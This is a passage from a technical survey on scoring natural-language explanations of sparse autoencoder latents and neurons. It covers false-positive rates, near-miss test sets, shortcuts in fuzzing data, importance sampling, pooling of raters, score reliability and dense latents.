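Here *R*/*F* is 0.10/0.01, or 10. The balanced sample multiplies this by 1 and the corpus multiplies it by 1/99.

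A researcher could use this formula to correct for the mix, but only with a good estimate of *F*. A sample of 100 random silent tokens has a 37% chance of containing no false matches, which would make the measured precision 100%. Even with no false matches in the sample, *F* could plausibly be as high as 3%, and the precision in the corpus would then be about 3%. For a precision of 90%, this explanation could have only 11 false matches among the 99,000 silent tokens, so a random sample of them would contain on average one false match per 9,000 tokens.

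The rarer a feature is, the lower the false-positive rate its explanation needs to reach the same precision. An explanation that covers every activation but also fits 1% of silent inputs has a precision of 50% if the feature is active on 1% of inputs, 9% if it is active on 0.1%, and 1% if it is active on 0.01%. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* warns that a quickly recognisable pattern in a latent's activations can create an illusion of interpretability, because the explanation it suggests may be much too broad. The paper argues that OpenAI's simulation score depends disproportionately on recall, and that the problem gets worse as larger SAEs produce sparser and more specific latents.

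"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" replaces English explanations with short token patterns that a program can match using little compute, because measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator was considered too expensive. The program builds the patterns from up to 16 passages that activate a latent. It cuts each passage to the shortest ending that still produces at least half the original activation, then replaces each token that doesn't matter with a wildcard. For SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents per token, these patterns had more than 1.5 times the recall they had for standard SAEs, with slightly lower precision. Token patterns can't describe a topic or a tone, so this result is only weak evidence about the precision of explanations in English.

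Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, show the effect of low precision in practice. They trained a transcoder on one layer of Pythia 160M, with 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active on each token. Llama 3 8B then predicted each latent's activation from its explanation and the text, and the researchers put the predictions back into the model. They point out that if just 1% of silent latents were predicted to be active, that would add about 320 false activations, ten times the true number of active latents. The actual error rate was around 20%, or roughly 6,500 latents per token.

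Paulo and Belrose then adjusted the predictions so that each latent was active about as often as it should be. This removed many false activations but also many correct ones, and the model's loss was about as high as when they set the layer's whole output to zero. They attribute this to explanations that lack detail. Some of the errors may instead come from the scorer, since a model of this size can misjudge whether text fits even a good explanation.

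### Why random silent passages are easy to reject

Most random passages are unrelated to a given explanation, so a scorer can reject them with only a rough idea of the subject. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001". If the two years are equally common, the explanation's precision is 0.5. If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, there is about a 0.5% chance that at least one of the five random excerpts in OpenAI's test set mentions it, so the explanation will nearly always get a perfect score. Top-and-random correlation failed the extra-labels test for the same reason.

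A better test includes near misses, which are passages that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. EleutherAI used the SAE to look for them. Large SAEs often split a concept among several latents with similar decoder directions, so text that activates one of these latents is likely to be a near miss for the others. But these latents can also activate on the same text. EleutherAI's method didn't fully account for this, so the group left the results in an appendix.

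*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) handles the overlap by requiring the tested latent to be silent. For each latent, the test set has up to 50 activating passages from four bands of activation strength, 50 random silent passages, and up to 50 harder silent passages on which a latent with a similar decoder direction is active. Two language models write explanations and test each other's. The paper reports scores for the two kinds of silent passage separately, which shows how much a good result depends on the easier, random ones.

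Suppose that all 990 false matches in the hypothetical example are among 2,000 silent tokens that activate a neighbouring latent. A sample of 100 random silent tokens would contain one false match on average, while a sample of 100 of these near misses would contain about 50. The explanation would correctly exclude about 99% of the first sample and 50% of the second. Sampling near misses finds the error much more efficiently, but the 50% can't be used as an estimate for the corpus, because near misses make up only 2% of its silent tokens. The method also misses any confusing text for which the SAE has no neighbouring latent.

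McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found many labels that such a test might show to be too broad. Researchers had labelled 722 SAE latents by hand using only 235 different labels, and 101 of the latents had the label "plural nouns". Some of this repetition is harmless, because the 101 latents come from 18 layers of two models, and latents in different layers can respond to the same words. But if two latents in the same SAE are active on different plural nouns, the label is too broad for both.

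McCann proposes a discrimination score to detect explanations that also fit a neighbouring latent. Each comparison pairs a passage that activates the latent but not its neighbour with one that does the reverse. The scorer judges how well each passage fits the explanation, and the score is the share of pairs in which the first passage fits better. If an explanation such as "plural nouns" describes both latents, the score will be about 0.5. McCann suggests 32 pairs per latent but didn't run the test, so it is unclear how far scores would fall. McCann also mentions a proposal by Ma and colleagues to choose passages where the latent is silent by their similarity in meaning, which wouldn't require a neighbouring latent.

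### Writing new text that fits

Researchers can also generate text that fits an explanation and check whether it activates the feature. The precision of 0.64 in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* comes from this kind of test. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases per neuron and put each one in a sentence. The researchers reviewed the sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid.

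One neuron with an explanation about reflexive pronouns was active on "They blamed themselves" but silent on "herself" in another sentence. A neuron for colour words was active in a sentence about a violet and pink sky but silent on "magenta". The explanations were still far better than explanations taken from other neurons, which had an average F1 of zero.

The 0.64 doesn't estimate precision in the corpus, because every listed phrase counts equally, whether common or rare, and the model chooses which phrases to list. That choice matters most for vague explanations. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the words "related to". A similarly vague one is "mentions of pizza and related food items", where the related items could be only pizza toppings or all Italian food.

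EleutherAI tried a similar test on 300 explanations of GPT-2 latents, with ten generated examples for each. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the generated text didn't activate the latent. The group notes that the explanations may have left out important context or that the generating model may have written poor examples. Generated text can also make an explanation look too good. If a model writes only sentences with "don't stop" for the explanation "the word stop", those sentences don't test other uses of the word.

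### Feature sensitivity

When a latent is silent on text that fits its explanation, the explanation may be too broad, or the latent may fail to activate on part of the concept. Tian and colleagues isolated the second problem by leaving out the explanation. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and measured the share that activated the latent. In early trials, adding an automated description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, and the researchers suspected that some descriptions were too general.

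SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B had an average sensitivity between 0.92 and 0.94 when they had about 65,000 latents, and between 0.85 and 0.87 when they had about a million. Wider SAEs also had lower sensitivity across seven SAE designs, including one intended to avoid the problems of scaling. In one of the largest SAEs, 1,347 of the tested latents had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

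Low sensitivity could also mean the generated texts were poor imitations. To check this, the researchers had people compare 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a latent with passages that activated it. The raters judged 79% of the generated texts indistinguishable from the activating passages, compared with 83% for real activating text, so poor imitation probably explains few of the failures.

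One likely cause is feature absorption, in which a general latent stays silent where a more specific one is active. A latent for mathematics might be silent on algebra because the SAE has a separate algebra latent. The training penalty encourages this because activating one latent instead of two makes the representation sparser. The "sta" latent that is silent on "state" fits this pattern.

These averages cover only some of the latents. Tian and colleagues excluded those with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens and those that often stopped activating on shortened versions of their passages. This removed 51% of latents in the 65,000-latent SAEs and 79% in the million-latent SAEs. The width comparison is therefore between selected groups, although the trend remained after the researchers controlled for how often latents are active.

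The test also depends heavily on strong activations. Ten of the 15 passages were top-activating examples, and the sampling rule for the other five favoured higher activations. A latent could therefore have perfect sensitivity even if its weak activations have a different meaning.

### The four measures in FADE

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, combine generated text, corpus text and changes to the subject model:

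- Clarity compares activations on texts that a language model writes to fit the explanation with activations on random text. If *p* is the share of pairs in which the written text has the higher activation, clarity is |2*p* − 1|.
- Responsiveness uses the same formula on corpus passages drawn from both the highest activations and lower percentiles. A language model rates how well each passage fits, and the calculation leaves out partial matches.
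- Purity uses the same ratings to measure whether the passages with the highest activations fit the explanation. It is the average precision, which combines results from every possible activation threshold.
- Faithfulness measures how much more often the subject model writes about the concept when the researchers change the feature's activation. If a share *R*₀ of continuations contain the concept when the feature is at zero, and the best setting raises this to *R*, faithfulness is (*R* − *R*₀)/(1 − *R*₀).

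Purity uses average precision, but it is closer to the recall of an explanation because it mainly measures how much of the strongly activating text the explanation covers. One feature in the study activates on the idiom "under someone's belt", but its explanation is just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, probably because the strongly activating passages all contained "belt" and few of the others did. Clarity was low because texts written about belts didn't activate the feature. Clarity is therefore the best measure for detecting explanations that are too broad.

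Puri and colleagues tested 1,000 features per setting, with GPT-4o mini as the rater and writer. For Gemma 2 2B, the averages for explanations written from top-activating examples were:

| Measure | Neurons | SAE, 16,000 latents | SAE, 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Responsiveness | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Purity | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Faithfulness | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

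The explanations of SAE latents were often close to the right concept but not specific enough to generate text that activated the latent. Puri and colleagues suggest that wider SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes the concepts harder to describe. The latents themselves may instead cause part of the fall in clarity, since Tian and colleagues found a decline with width even without using explanations.

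The study also found that descriptions with high simulation scores can still have low purity. It used descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B neurons from earlier work by Choi and colleagues. The 10% with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the whole sample, and worse purity.

### Shortcuts in the scoring data

The way a program prepares silent passages can also make them easy to recognise. Chen examined fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random latents from an SAE for GPT-2 small. Each run has 20 activating passages and five silent ones. The activating passages are 17 tokens long and centred on the peak activation, which falls on the middle token in 91.3% of them. The middle token is therefore nearly always marked in activating passages but rarely in silent ones, where the marks are elsewhere.

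This lets a simple rule find the activating passages without using the explanation or the text:

| Method | Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-token rule | Whether the middle token has a mark | 0.979 |
| Count rule | How many tokens have marks | 0.969 |
| Language models | The explanation and the marked text | 0.838 |

The count rule has a balanced accuracy of 0.969 over 1,001 stored runs. It accepts a passage if its number of marked tokens differs from the number used in that latent's silent passages. The rule works because silent passages have 3.6 marks on average and activating ones have 1.9. Its accuracy doesn't measure how good the explanations are or how well the language models judged them.

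The stored runs don't record which tokens had marks, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the program's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia used. This uncertainty matters more for the middle-token rule, whose balanced accuracy would be 0.880 if the marks in silent passages were in uniformly random positions instead. The count rule doesn't depend on where those marks are, so its score of 0.969 is more certain.

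Other scoring data have different shortcuts. The current version of EleutherAI's software doesn't centre passages by default, but in silent passages it always marks the same position. A rule that checks this position has a balanced accuracy of 0.978. In OpenAI's data, the five top-activating excerpts come first in each neuron's file. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 didn't see this order, so it couldn't have used the shortcut.

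There is little evidence so far that language models use the middle-token shortcut. Among the stored fuzzing items for 50 latents, only 16 per scorer had marks that pointed to the wrong answer, and the models rarely followed them. Chen could not determine whether the models use the number of marks.

Chen also used a commercial model called Jev to compare simulation scores on the centred passages with scores on ordinary text cut at random positions. The average score for 49 latents fell from 0.478 on the centred passages to 0.331 on the ordinary text, but the scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. The comparison doesn't show that centring changes which latents score best. The passages also differed in length and in their mix of active and silent text, so centring may not account for the whole fall.

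To remove the shortcuts, Chen recommends cutting passages at random positions and drawing the marks in silent passages from the same distribution as those in activating ones. Any rule based only on the marks would then have an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5, though Chen hasn't built a test set with matched marks. Another useful control is to give each feature a different feature's explanation. On the randomly cut passages, this reduced Jev's score from 0.331 to 0.013, so the score depended on the explanations. But "the word stop" would also beat an unrelated explanation for the "don't stop" latent, so this control can't replace a test on near misses.

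## Estimating a score over all inputs at an affordable cost

Recording a feature's activations over a whole corpus takes fairly little work, because the subject model computes them whenever it processes the text. Checking which inputs an explanation fits takes much more, since a person or a language model has to judge each one. This is the main reason researchers score explanations on so few inputs and take so many of them from the top of the distribution.

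### What the judgements cost

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring each explanation on 100 passages:

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | 100,000 features, Llama 3.1 70B | 100,000 features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
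| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

In token-by-token simulation, the scorer writes out a prediction for every token. All-at-once simulation gets every prediction from a single pass over the prompt, but it needs the scorer's probabilities for the prompt's tokens, which providers of the leading closed models did not supply. Embedding scores are the cheapest, at about 4,000 input tokens per feature and $50 per 100,000 features.

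These costs rise in proportion to the number of passages. If one passage in a thousand activates a feature, a random sample needs about 100,000 passages to include 100 active ones. Detection with Llama would then cost about $5.88 per feature, or $588,000 for 100,000 features.

Human judgements cost even more. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, paid $0.06 for a task in which one rater judged 15 images. At that price, having three raters judge all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would cost $600 for one explanation of one neuron.

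### Importance sampling

Importance sampling lets researchers oversample the most informative inputs and then correct for the oversampling. Oikarinen and colleagues applied it to neurons in image models in 2025 and revised the method for the version published in 2026, *Beyond Top Activations*.

The method works because a correlation is an average. Let *ā*ᵢ be the activation on input *i* after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and let *c̄*ᵢ be the label for whether the explanation fits, rescaled in the same way. Over *N* inputs, the correlation is the mean of *ā*ᵢ*c̄*ᵢ. A uniform sample draws each input with probability *p* = 1/*N*. If the researcher instead draws *n* inputs with probabilities *q*, the estimate is

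$$\hat\rho=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i$$

where *S* is the sample. An input that is ten times as likely to enter the sample counts a tenth as much, so the estimate is still for the whole corpus.

The variance is lowest when *q* is proportional to |*ā*ᵢ*c̄*ᵢ|. The researcher knows the activations but not the labels, so Oikarinen and colleagues use SigLIP, the image-and-text model, to guess them. Their final rule mixes the resulting distribution with uniform sampling:

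$$q(x)=0.8\,q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x)+0.2\,p(x),\qquad q_{\text{SigLIP}}(x_i)\propto|\bar a_i\,\bar c_i^{\,\text{SigLIP}}|$$

The uniform part gives every image some chance of being selected, even if SigLIP is wrong about it, and keeps every weight *p*/*q* at 5 or below. The 2025 version had no uniform part and added only 0.001 to the product, so an image with a product near zero could have a weight in the hundreds.

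Top-and-random sampling is the same idea with the weights left out. In the earlier worked example, a corpus of 100,000 tokens contains 100 strongly active tokens that the explanation fits, 900 weakly active ones that it misses and 990 false matches. A sample of 180 tokens would contain, on average:

| Kind of token | Uniform | Half top, half random | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly active, explanation fits | 0.2 | 90 | 134 |
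| Weakly active, explanation doesn't fit | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Silent, explanation fits | 1.8 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Silent, explanation doesn't fit | 176 | 88 | 39 |

The last column assumes that the guiding model is correct on every token. In the half-top, half-random sample, the correct weight is about 0.002 for a strongly active token and 2 for any other token. A large sample gives the corpus correlation of 0.25 with these weights, compared with 0.99 without them.

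Weighting removes the bias, but it can't make up for tokens missing from the sample. About 41% of the half-top, half-random samples would contain no false match, and the weighted estimate for those samples would be around 0.86. Only about 2% of the importance samples would contain no false match.

The rule for *q* minimises the variance only if the mean and standard deviation of the labels are already known, but researchers have to estimate both from the same sample. In this example, both depend mostly on the false matches, which make up 990 of the 1,090 tokens that the explanation fits but only about four of the 180 draws. For an explanation this broad, a rule that drew more false matches would probably give an even more accurate estimate.

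Without a guiding model that takes little compute to run, researchers can make *q* depend on activation alone. Oikarinen and colleagues found that sampling roughly in proportion to *ā*² was less accurate than sampling with SigLIP but much more accurate than uniform sampling. For an SAE latent, though, this rule gives the same probability to every input that doesn't activate the latent, so it doesn't help find false matches.

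### Pooling several raters

Human labels also contain errors, which matter most when the concept is rare. In their validation study, Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, erred on about 23% of judgements. At that rate, at least two of three raters would wrongly accept 13% of the images that don't contain the concept. If the concept appears in one image in a thousand, majority voting would produce over 150 false positives for every true positive.

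The remedy is to combine the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. If α of *m* raters say yes, each rater has an error rate η and the prior is β, Bayes' rule gives

$$c=\frac{\beta(1-\eta)^{\alpha}\eta^{m-\alpha}}{\beta(1-\eta)^{\alpha}\eta^{m-\alpha}+(1-\beta)\eta^{\alpha}(1-\eta)^{m-\alpha}}$$

With a prior of 0.05, two yes votes out of three give a label of 0.15, and three yes votes give 0.66. Majority voting gives 1 in both cases. The prior can also come from SigLIP, and if SigLIP puts the probability at 0.9, two yes votes out of three raise it to 0.97.

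The formula assumes that raters make errors independently, so it can't correct an error that most raters share, such as a common misunderstanding of an explanation. A SigLIP prior can also favour explanations that agree with SigLIP. The 2025 study compared five explanation methods, including Linear Explanations, which used SigLIP to choose its concepts. Linear Explanations came first on neurons in a vision transformer, leading CLIP-Dissect by 0.03 with the same prior for every image and by 0.05 with the SigLIP prior. The standard errors of the individual scores were about 0.02.

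### How much the two methods save

The published savings are much smaller than those in the 2025 version:

| | 2025 version | Published version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in inputs from importance sampling | About 30 times | About 13 times |
| Further reduction in ratings from pooling | About 5 times | About 3 times |
| Combined reduction | About 150 times | About 40 times |
| Estimated rater error | 13% | 23% |
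| Images and raters per explanation | 90 images, 2 raters | 180 images, 3 raters |
| Cost of 1,000 explanations without the methods | $108,000 | About $90,000 |
| Cost with the methods | $720 | $2,160 |

The later figures are the better guide because they come from a validation study of ten neurons with 600 images each, compared with five neurons and 300 images in 2025. The higher costs in both versions are estimates of what a study of similar accuracy would cost, since nobody ran one.

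Both validation studies used explanations taken from ImageNet categories, such as "lizard", which SigLIP probably recognises well. SigLIP alone, without human raters, had only about 15% more error than the human study, so it already provided most of the accuracy for explanations like these. The savings could be smaller for vague or unusual explanations.

In the published study of 200 neurons, Linear Explanations scored highest, with an average correlation of only about 0.2. It probably came first because it was the only method tested that fits the whole range of activations. Raters who check only the top images would have trouble detecting that the correlation is this low.

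These studies tested only neurons in image models, so the savings may differ for SAE latents in language models. An embedding model could take SigLIP's place. At the price that Paulo and colleagues give, embedding a 10-million-token corpus in 32-token passages would cost less than $2, and researchers could reuse the embeddings for every explanation. However, embedding scores agree only weakly with human ratings. Using poor scores to guide sampling doesn't bias the estimate as long as the weights are correct, but it makes the estimate noisier.

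### Combining results from different activation levels

Stratified samples need weights too. Suppose a test measures the share *R*_b of active passages that the explanation covers in each band *b* of activation strength. If the band contains *n*_b active passages in the corpus, with mean activation *m*_b, recall over all active passages is

$$R_{\text{count}}=\frac{\sum_b n_b R_b}{\sum_b n_b}$$

and the share of the total activation that the explanation covers is approximately

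$$R_{\text{strength}}=\frac{\sum_b n_b m_b R_b}{\sum_b n_b m_b}$$

A plain average over ten deciles is already weighted by count, but a plain average over equal-width intervals can be badly wrong.

For example, take a latent with exponentially distributed activations and a maximum ten times the mean. Its explanation covers 95% of passages in the highest decile, 85% in the next, and so on down to 5% in the lowest. The same results then give very different overall figures:

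| Weighting | Recall |
|---|---|
| By count | 0.50 |
| By activation | 0.75 |
| By squared activation | 0.86 |
| None, averaged over eleven equal-width intervals | 0.86 |

The first figure estimates how often the label fits when the latent is active. The second is more useful for estimating how much of the latent's activity the explanation covers. Weighting by squared activation is closer to how a correlation weights passages. The last figure mostly reflects the highest intervals, which contain few passages. With ten test passages per decile, each of the first three figures has a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points, so the differences between them come mainly from the weights.

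Paulo and colleagues prefer to treat an explanation as a yes-or-no classifier, which gives weak and strong activations equal weight. They argue that most of a sparse latent's variance could be captured by predicting its average non-zero activation whenever it is active, and zero otherwise. How much this captures depends on how the non-zero activations are distributed. If they are exponentially distributed and the latent is rare, the prediction captures only half the variance, even when it correctly identifies whether the latent is active on every token.

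Researchers should find the means of the labels, their squares and their products with the activations for each decile and for the silent inputs, then combine these means, weighting each group by its share of the corpus. They can then calculate a single correlation from the combined means. Averaging separate correlations from each decile would leave out the differences between deciles and between active and silent inputs.

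### How stable the scores are

Even a correctly weighted score can change when a researcher repeats the test. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this for individual features with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value near 1 means that repeated tests give a feature nearly the same score, and values below 0.5 usually count as poor. The first figure in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B:

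| What the researchers changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer model | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

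The sampling of examples accounted for 67% and 62% of the variance in purity on the two models. On Apertus-8B, the corpus accounted for 50% of the variance in detection scores and the SAE's architecture for 11%. A change of corpus can reveal a real difference, since a latent may have a clear meaning in code and a vague one in news. But scores were also unstable between two corpora of general web text, where this explanation is less plausible.

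The instability matters most when selecting the best-scoring features. On simulation, detection and purity, the ten or twenty highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with those from another about as much as randomly chosen features would.

Averaging several draws improves reliability if the intraclass correlation is above zero. If the correlation is 0.18 for one draw, the standard formula for the reliability of an average gives about 0.5 for five draws and 0.75 for 14. At 0.07, the value for detection on Apertus-8B, reaching 0.5 would take about 14 draws. These estimates are rough because the measured values are uncertain and a low value can also mean that the features differ little in quality.

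Averages over many features are much steadier. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. SAEBench's automated interpretability test scores explanations of 1,000 randomly chosen latents. Over five runs with different random seeds on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the mean score was 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, or 0.5% of the mean.

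The scores of individual latents can still be unstable. When Chanin kept the latents fixed, the standard deviation of the mean score was 0.002 to 0.003 across four SAEs. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of a single latent's score is about 0.06 to 0.09.

Chanin also calculated how far apart two SAEs' scores must be before a single run of each is good evidence of a difference. If *s* is the standard deviation over five runs, the threshold is

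$$|\Delta|^*=t_{0.025,4}\,s\sqrt{2}\approx 3.93\,s$$

Here *t* is the critical value of the *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom. For automated interpretability the threshold is 0.016. Averaging several runs lowers it, to about 2.3*s* for three runs of each SAE and 1.5*s* for five. (The multipliers printed in the paper, 1.6 and 1.0, are lower than its own formula gives.)

The useful range of scores is much narrower than the full scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller test with 200 latents, a trained SAE scored 0.790, and an SAE with random weights and about the same number of active latents per token scored 0.694. The single-run threshold of 0.016 is about a sixth of the gap between them. Four variants of one SAE design, each trained from three random seeds, did not differ reliably in automated interpretability.

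Other SAEBench tests were noisier. Targeted probe perturbation, for example, checks whether removing a few latents damages a classifier for one concept but not for others. At the default setting, the standard deviation of its score was 39% of the mean.

### A procedure for reporting scores by activation level

Reporting scores by activation level need not be expensive. With 100 active passages, 100 random silent ones and 50 near misses, detection with Llama would cost about $15 per 1,000 features at the prices above, or about $74 for five independent draws. The following procedure adds activation bands to the reporting checklist that van der Ben and colleagues recommend:

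1. Name the corpus, its size and the kind of text it contains. Say whether the test counts tokens or passages, and record the feature's activation on all of them. Report its density.
2. Sort the non-zero activations into deciles, and report each decile's range and its share of the total activation. Report the top 1% separately, since an average over the highest decile can hide a decline within it.
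3. Describe how the explainer's examples were chosen, and name the explainer and scorer models with their versions. Keep the test passages separate from those the explainer reads.
4. Draw the same number of test passages at random from each decile. Draw random silent passages and near misses as two further groups.
5. Report the share of passages that the scorer accepts in each group, with its standard error. Run the same test with an explanation written for another feature as a control.
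6. Report recall weighted by count and by activation. Calculate precision from the density and the random silent passages. Use near misses in the corpus estimate only if their weights are known.
7. Repeat the test with at least five new draws, and report the intraclass correlation and how much the highest-scoring features overlap between draws. Van der Ben and colleagues advise caution if the intraclass correlation is below 0.5 or the overlap is less than twice what chance would give.
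8. When comparing two SAEs, estimate the threshold for a reliable difference from repeated runs on those SAEs. Compare them decile by decile as well as overall, because two SAEs with the same average can differ in how well their explanations fit weak activations.

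## Features that are active on a large share of inputs

A fixed number of top-activating examples covers a smaller share of a feature's activity when the feature is active more often. In a corpus of 10 million tokens, a feature with a density of 0.01% is active on 1,000 tokens, so 20 examples make up 2% of them. A feature with a density of 20% is active on 2 million tokens, so 20 examples make up 0.001%.

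The low percentage matters mainly because the top examples are not a random sample. They become more extreme as the number of activations grows. If non-zero activations follow an exponential distribution, the 20 strongest start at about 3.9 times the mean for the first feature and 11.5 times the mean for the second, while half of all activations for both features are below 0.7 times the mean.

Tests that judge whole passages also work poorly for dense features. If a feature is active on a random 20% of tokens, 99.9% of 32-token passages will contain at least one active token and so count as active, whatever the explanation.

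### Whether dense latents are training artefacts

SAE training is supposed to produce latents that are rarely active, and many researchers took the dense ones for noise. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B. They call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. Their test has four steps:

1. Train an SAE on the model's internal state at layer 25 and find its dense latents.
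2. Remove everything in the internal state that lies along those latents' directions.
3. Train a new SAE on what remains.
4. As a control, do the same with an equal number of latents that are not dense.

The new SAE had almost no dense latents, while the control SAE still had many. If the training procedure alone produced dense latents, the new SAE would have developed many too. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 steps, so longer training doesn't remove them.

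Most dense latents also have a partner that points the opposite way. Sun and colleagues measure this with the score

$$s_i=\max_{j\neq i}\Big(\cos\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)},W_{\text{enc}}^{(j)}\big)\cdot\cos\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)},W_{\text{dec}}^{(j)}\big)\Big)$$

where the *W*s are the encoder and decoder directions of latents *i* and *j*. For an opposite pair both cosines are near −1, so the score is near 1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

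*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives these pairs from the SAE's own constraints. A latent can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative values. The theory also fits the observation that dense latents are active on no more than half of tokens. These pairs are hard to explain from top examples because each latent's examples show only one end of a scale. The scale's meaning may be clear only from comparing both ends, but the usual procedure explains each latent separately.

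The retraining test doesn't establish that each dense latent has its own meaning. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, reports that SAEs with different random starting points find the same dense subspace but divide it into different latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes a similar ambiguity for the first principal component, the direction along which internal states vary most. One latent can reconstruct it, or several can together if the rest of their directions cancel out. A penalty on activation size favours the single latent. Adding this penalty raised the average overlap between the 50 most important latents of separate GPT-2 runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, although most of those latents were still only partly aligned with the component. The 50 latents weren't chosen for density, so this is indirect evidence about dense ones.

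The dense subspace therefore seems to be a property of the subject model, while how it is split into latents depends partly on the SAE. A single dense latent can be hard to explain even if the subspace as a whole has a clear function.

### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents from every layer into six classes, using automated tests with cut-offs they describe as reasonable rather than exact:

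| Class | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole context | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4, ignoring its sign |
| Context-binding | The main idea of the current stretch of text | Over 75% of changes under steering go in the intended direction |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Over 0.2 of the encoder's weight in the ten directions that affect the output least |
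| Alphabet | Next tokens that begin with a particular letter | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a first character |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUROC above 0.75 |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Fewer than half of the dense latents have been explained, and some of the others may be noisy mixtures of sparse features. Assigning a latent to a class doesn't always provide a usable explanation, since nullspace and principal-component latents are hard to interpret from the text that activates them.

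Often the explainer lacks the relevant information. A 32-token excerpt doesn't show how far it is from the start of its context. Alphabet latents, which make up 20% of the dense latents at layer 25, concern the token that comes next. The combined activation of one nullspace pair closely follows the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A reader can't see this entropy in a passage, and adding more passages to the prompt wouldn't change that.

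Context-binding latents are the most likely to mislead someone who reads top examples. One pair of these latents from layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test whether such latents take on a different meaning in each text, Sun and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B continue a text normally and then with its internal state pushed towards each latent of a pair. A language model judged which latent's activating phrases each continuation resembled. For the 11 best pairs, 2% to 5% of judgements were unclear when the phrases came from the same text, and 53% to 80% were unclear when they came from other texts.

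Explanations of one latent from that layer-12 pair changed in the same way. Given five examples from a single text, the explainer produced descriptions such as "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music". Given five from different texts, it produced "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". If a latent's strongest activations all come from a few documents, its explanation will probably name their subject and fail on other texts. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that these latents represent a single abstract property that nobody has identified, but steering produced ideas specific to each text.

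Dense features also occur in much larger dictionaries. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined the ten densest features of a transcoder with 30 million features and found plausible interpretations for six. Many concerned tokenisation or grammar, such as commas, newlines and content words. The team was surprised that training hadn't split them into sparser features, and suspected that all ten have some interpretable role. It found no opposite pairs, and attributed this to the different task transcoders perform. Ten features are too few to estimate reliably what share of dense features can be interpreted, and the team presented the work as preliminary.

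### Explanation scores at different densities

The clearest comparison of scores with density comes from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who found that scores fell as density rose in SAEs at every level of sparsity. They trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. For each latent, they gave the explainer top-activating examples, examples from each quantile and examples on which the latent was inactive. The scorer then estimated the latent's highest activation in each test passage, and the score was the rank correlation between these estimates and the true values.

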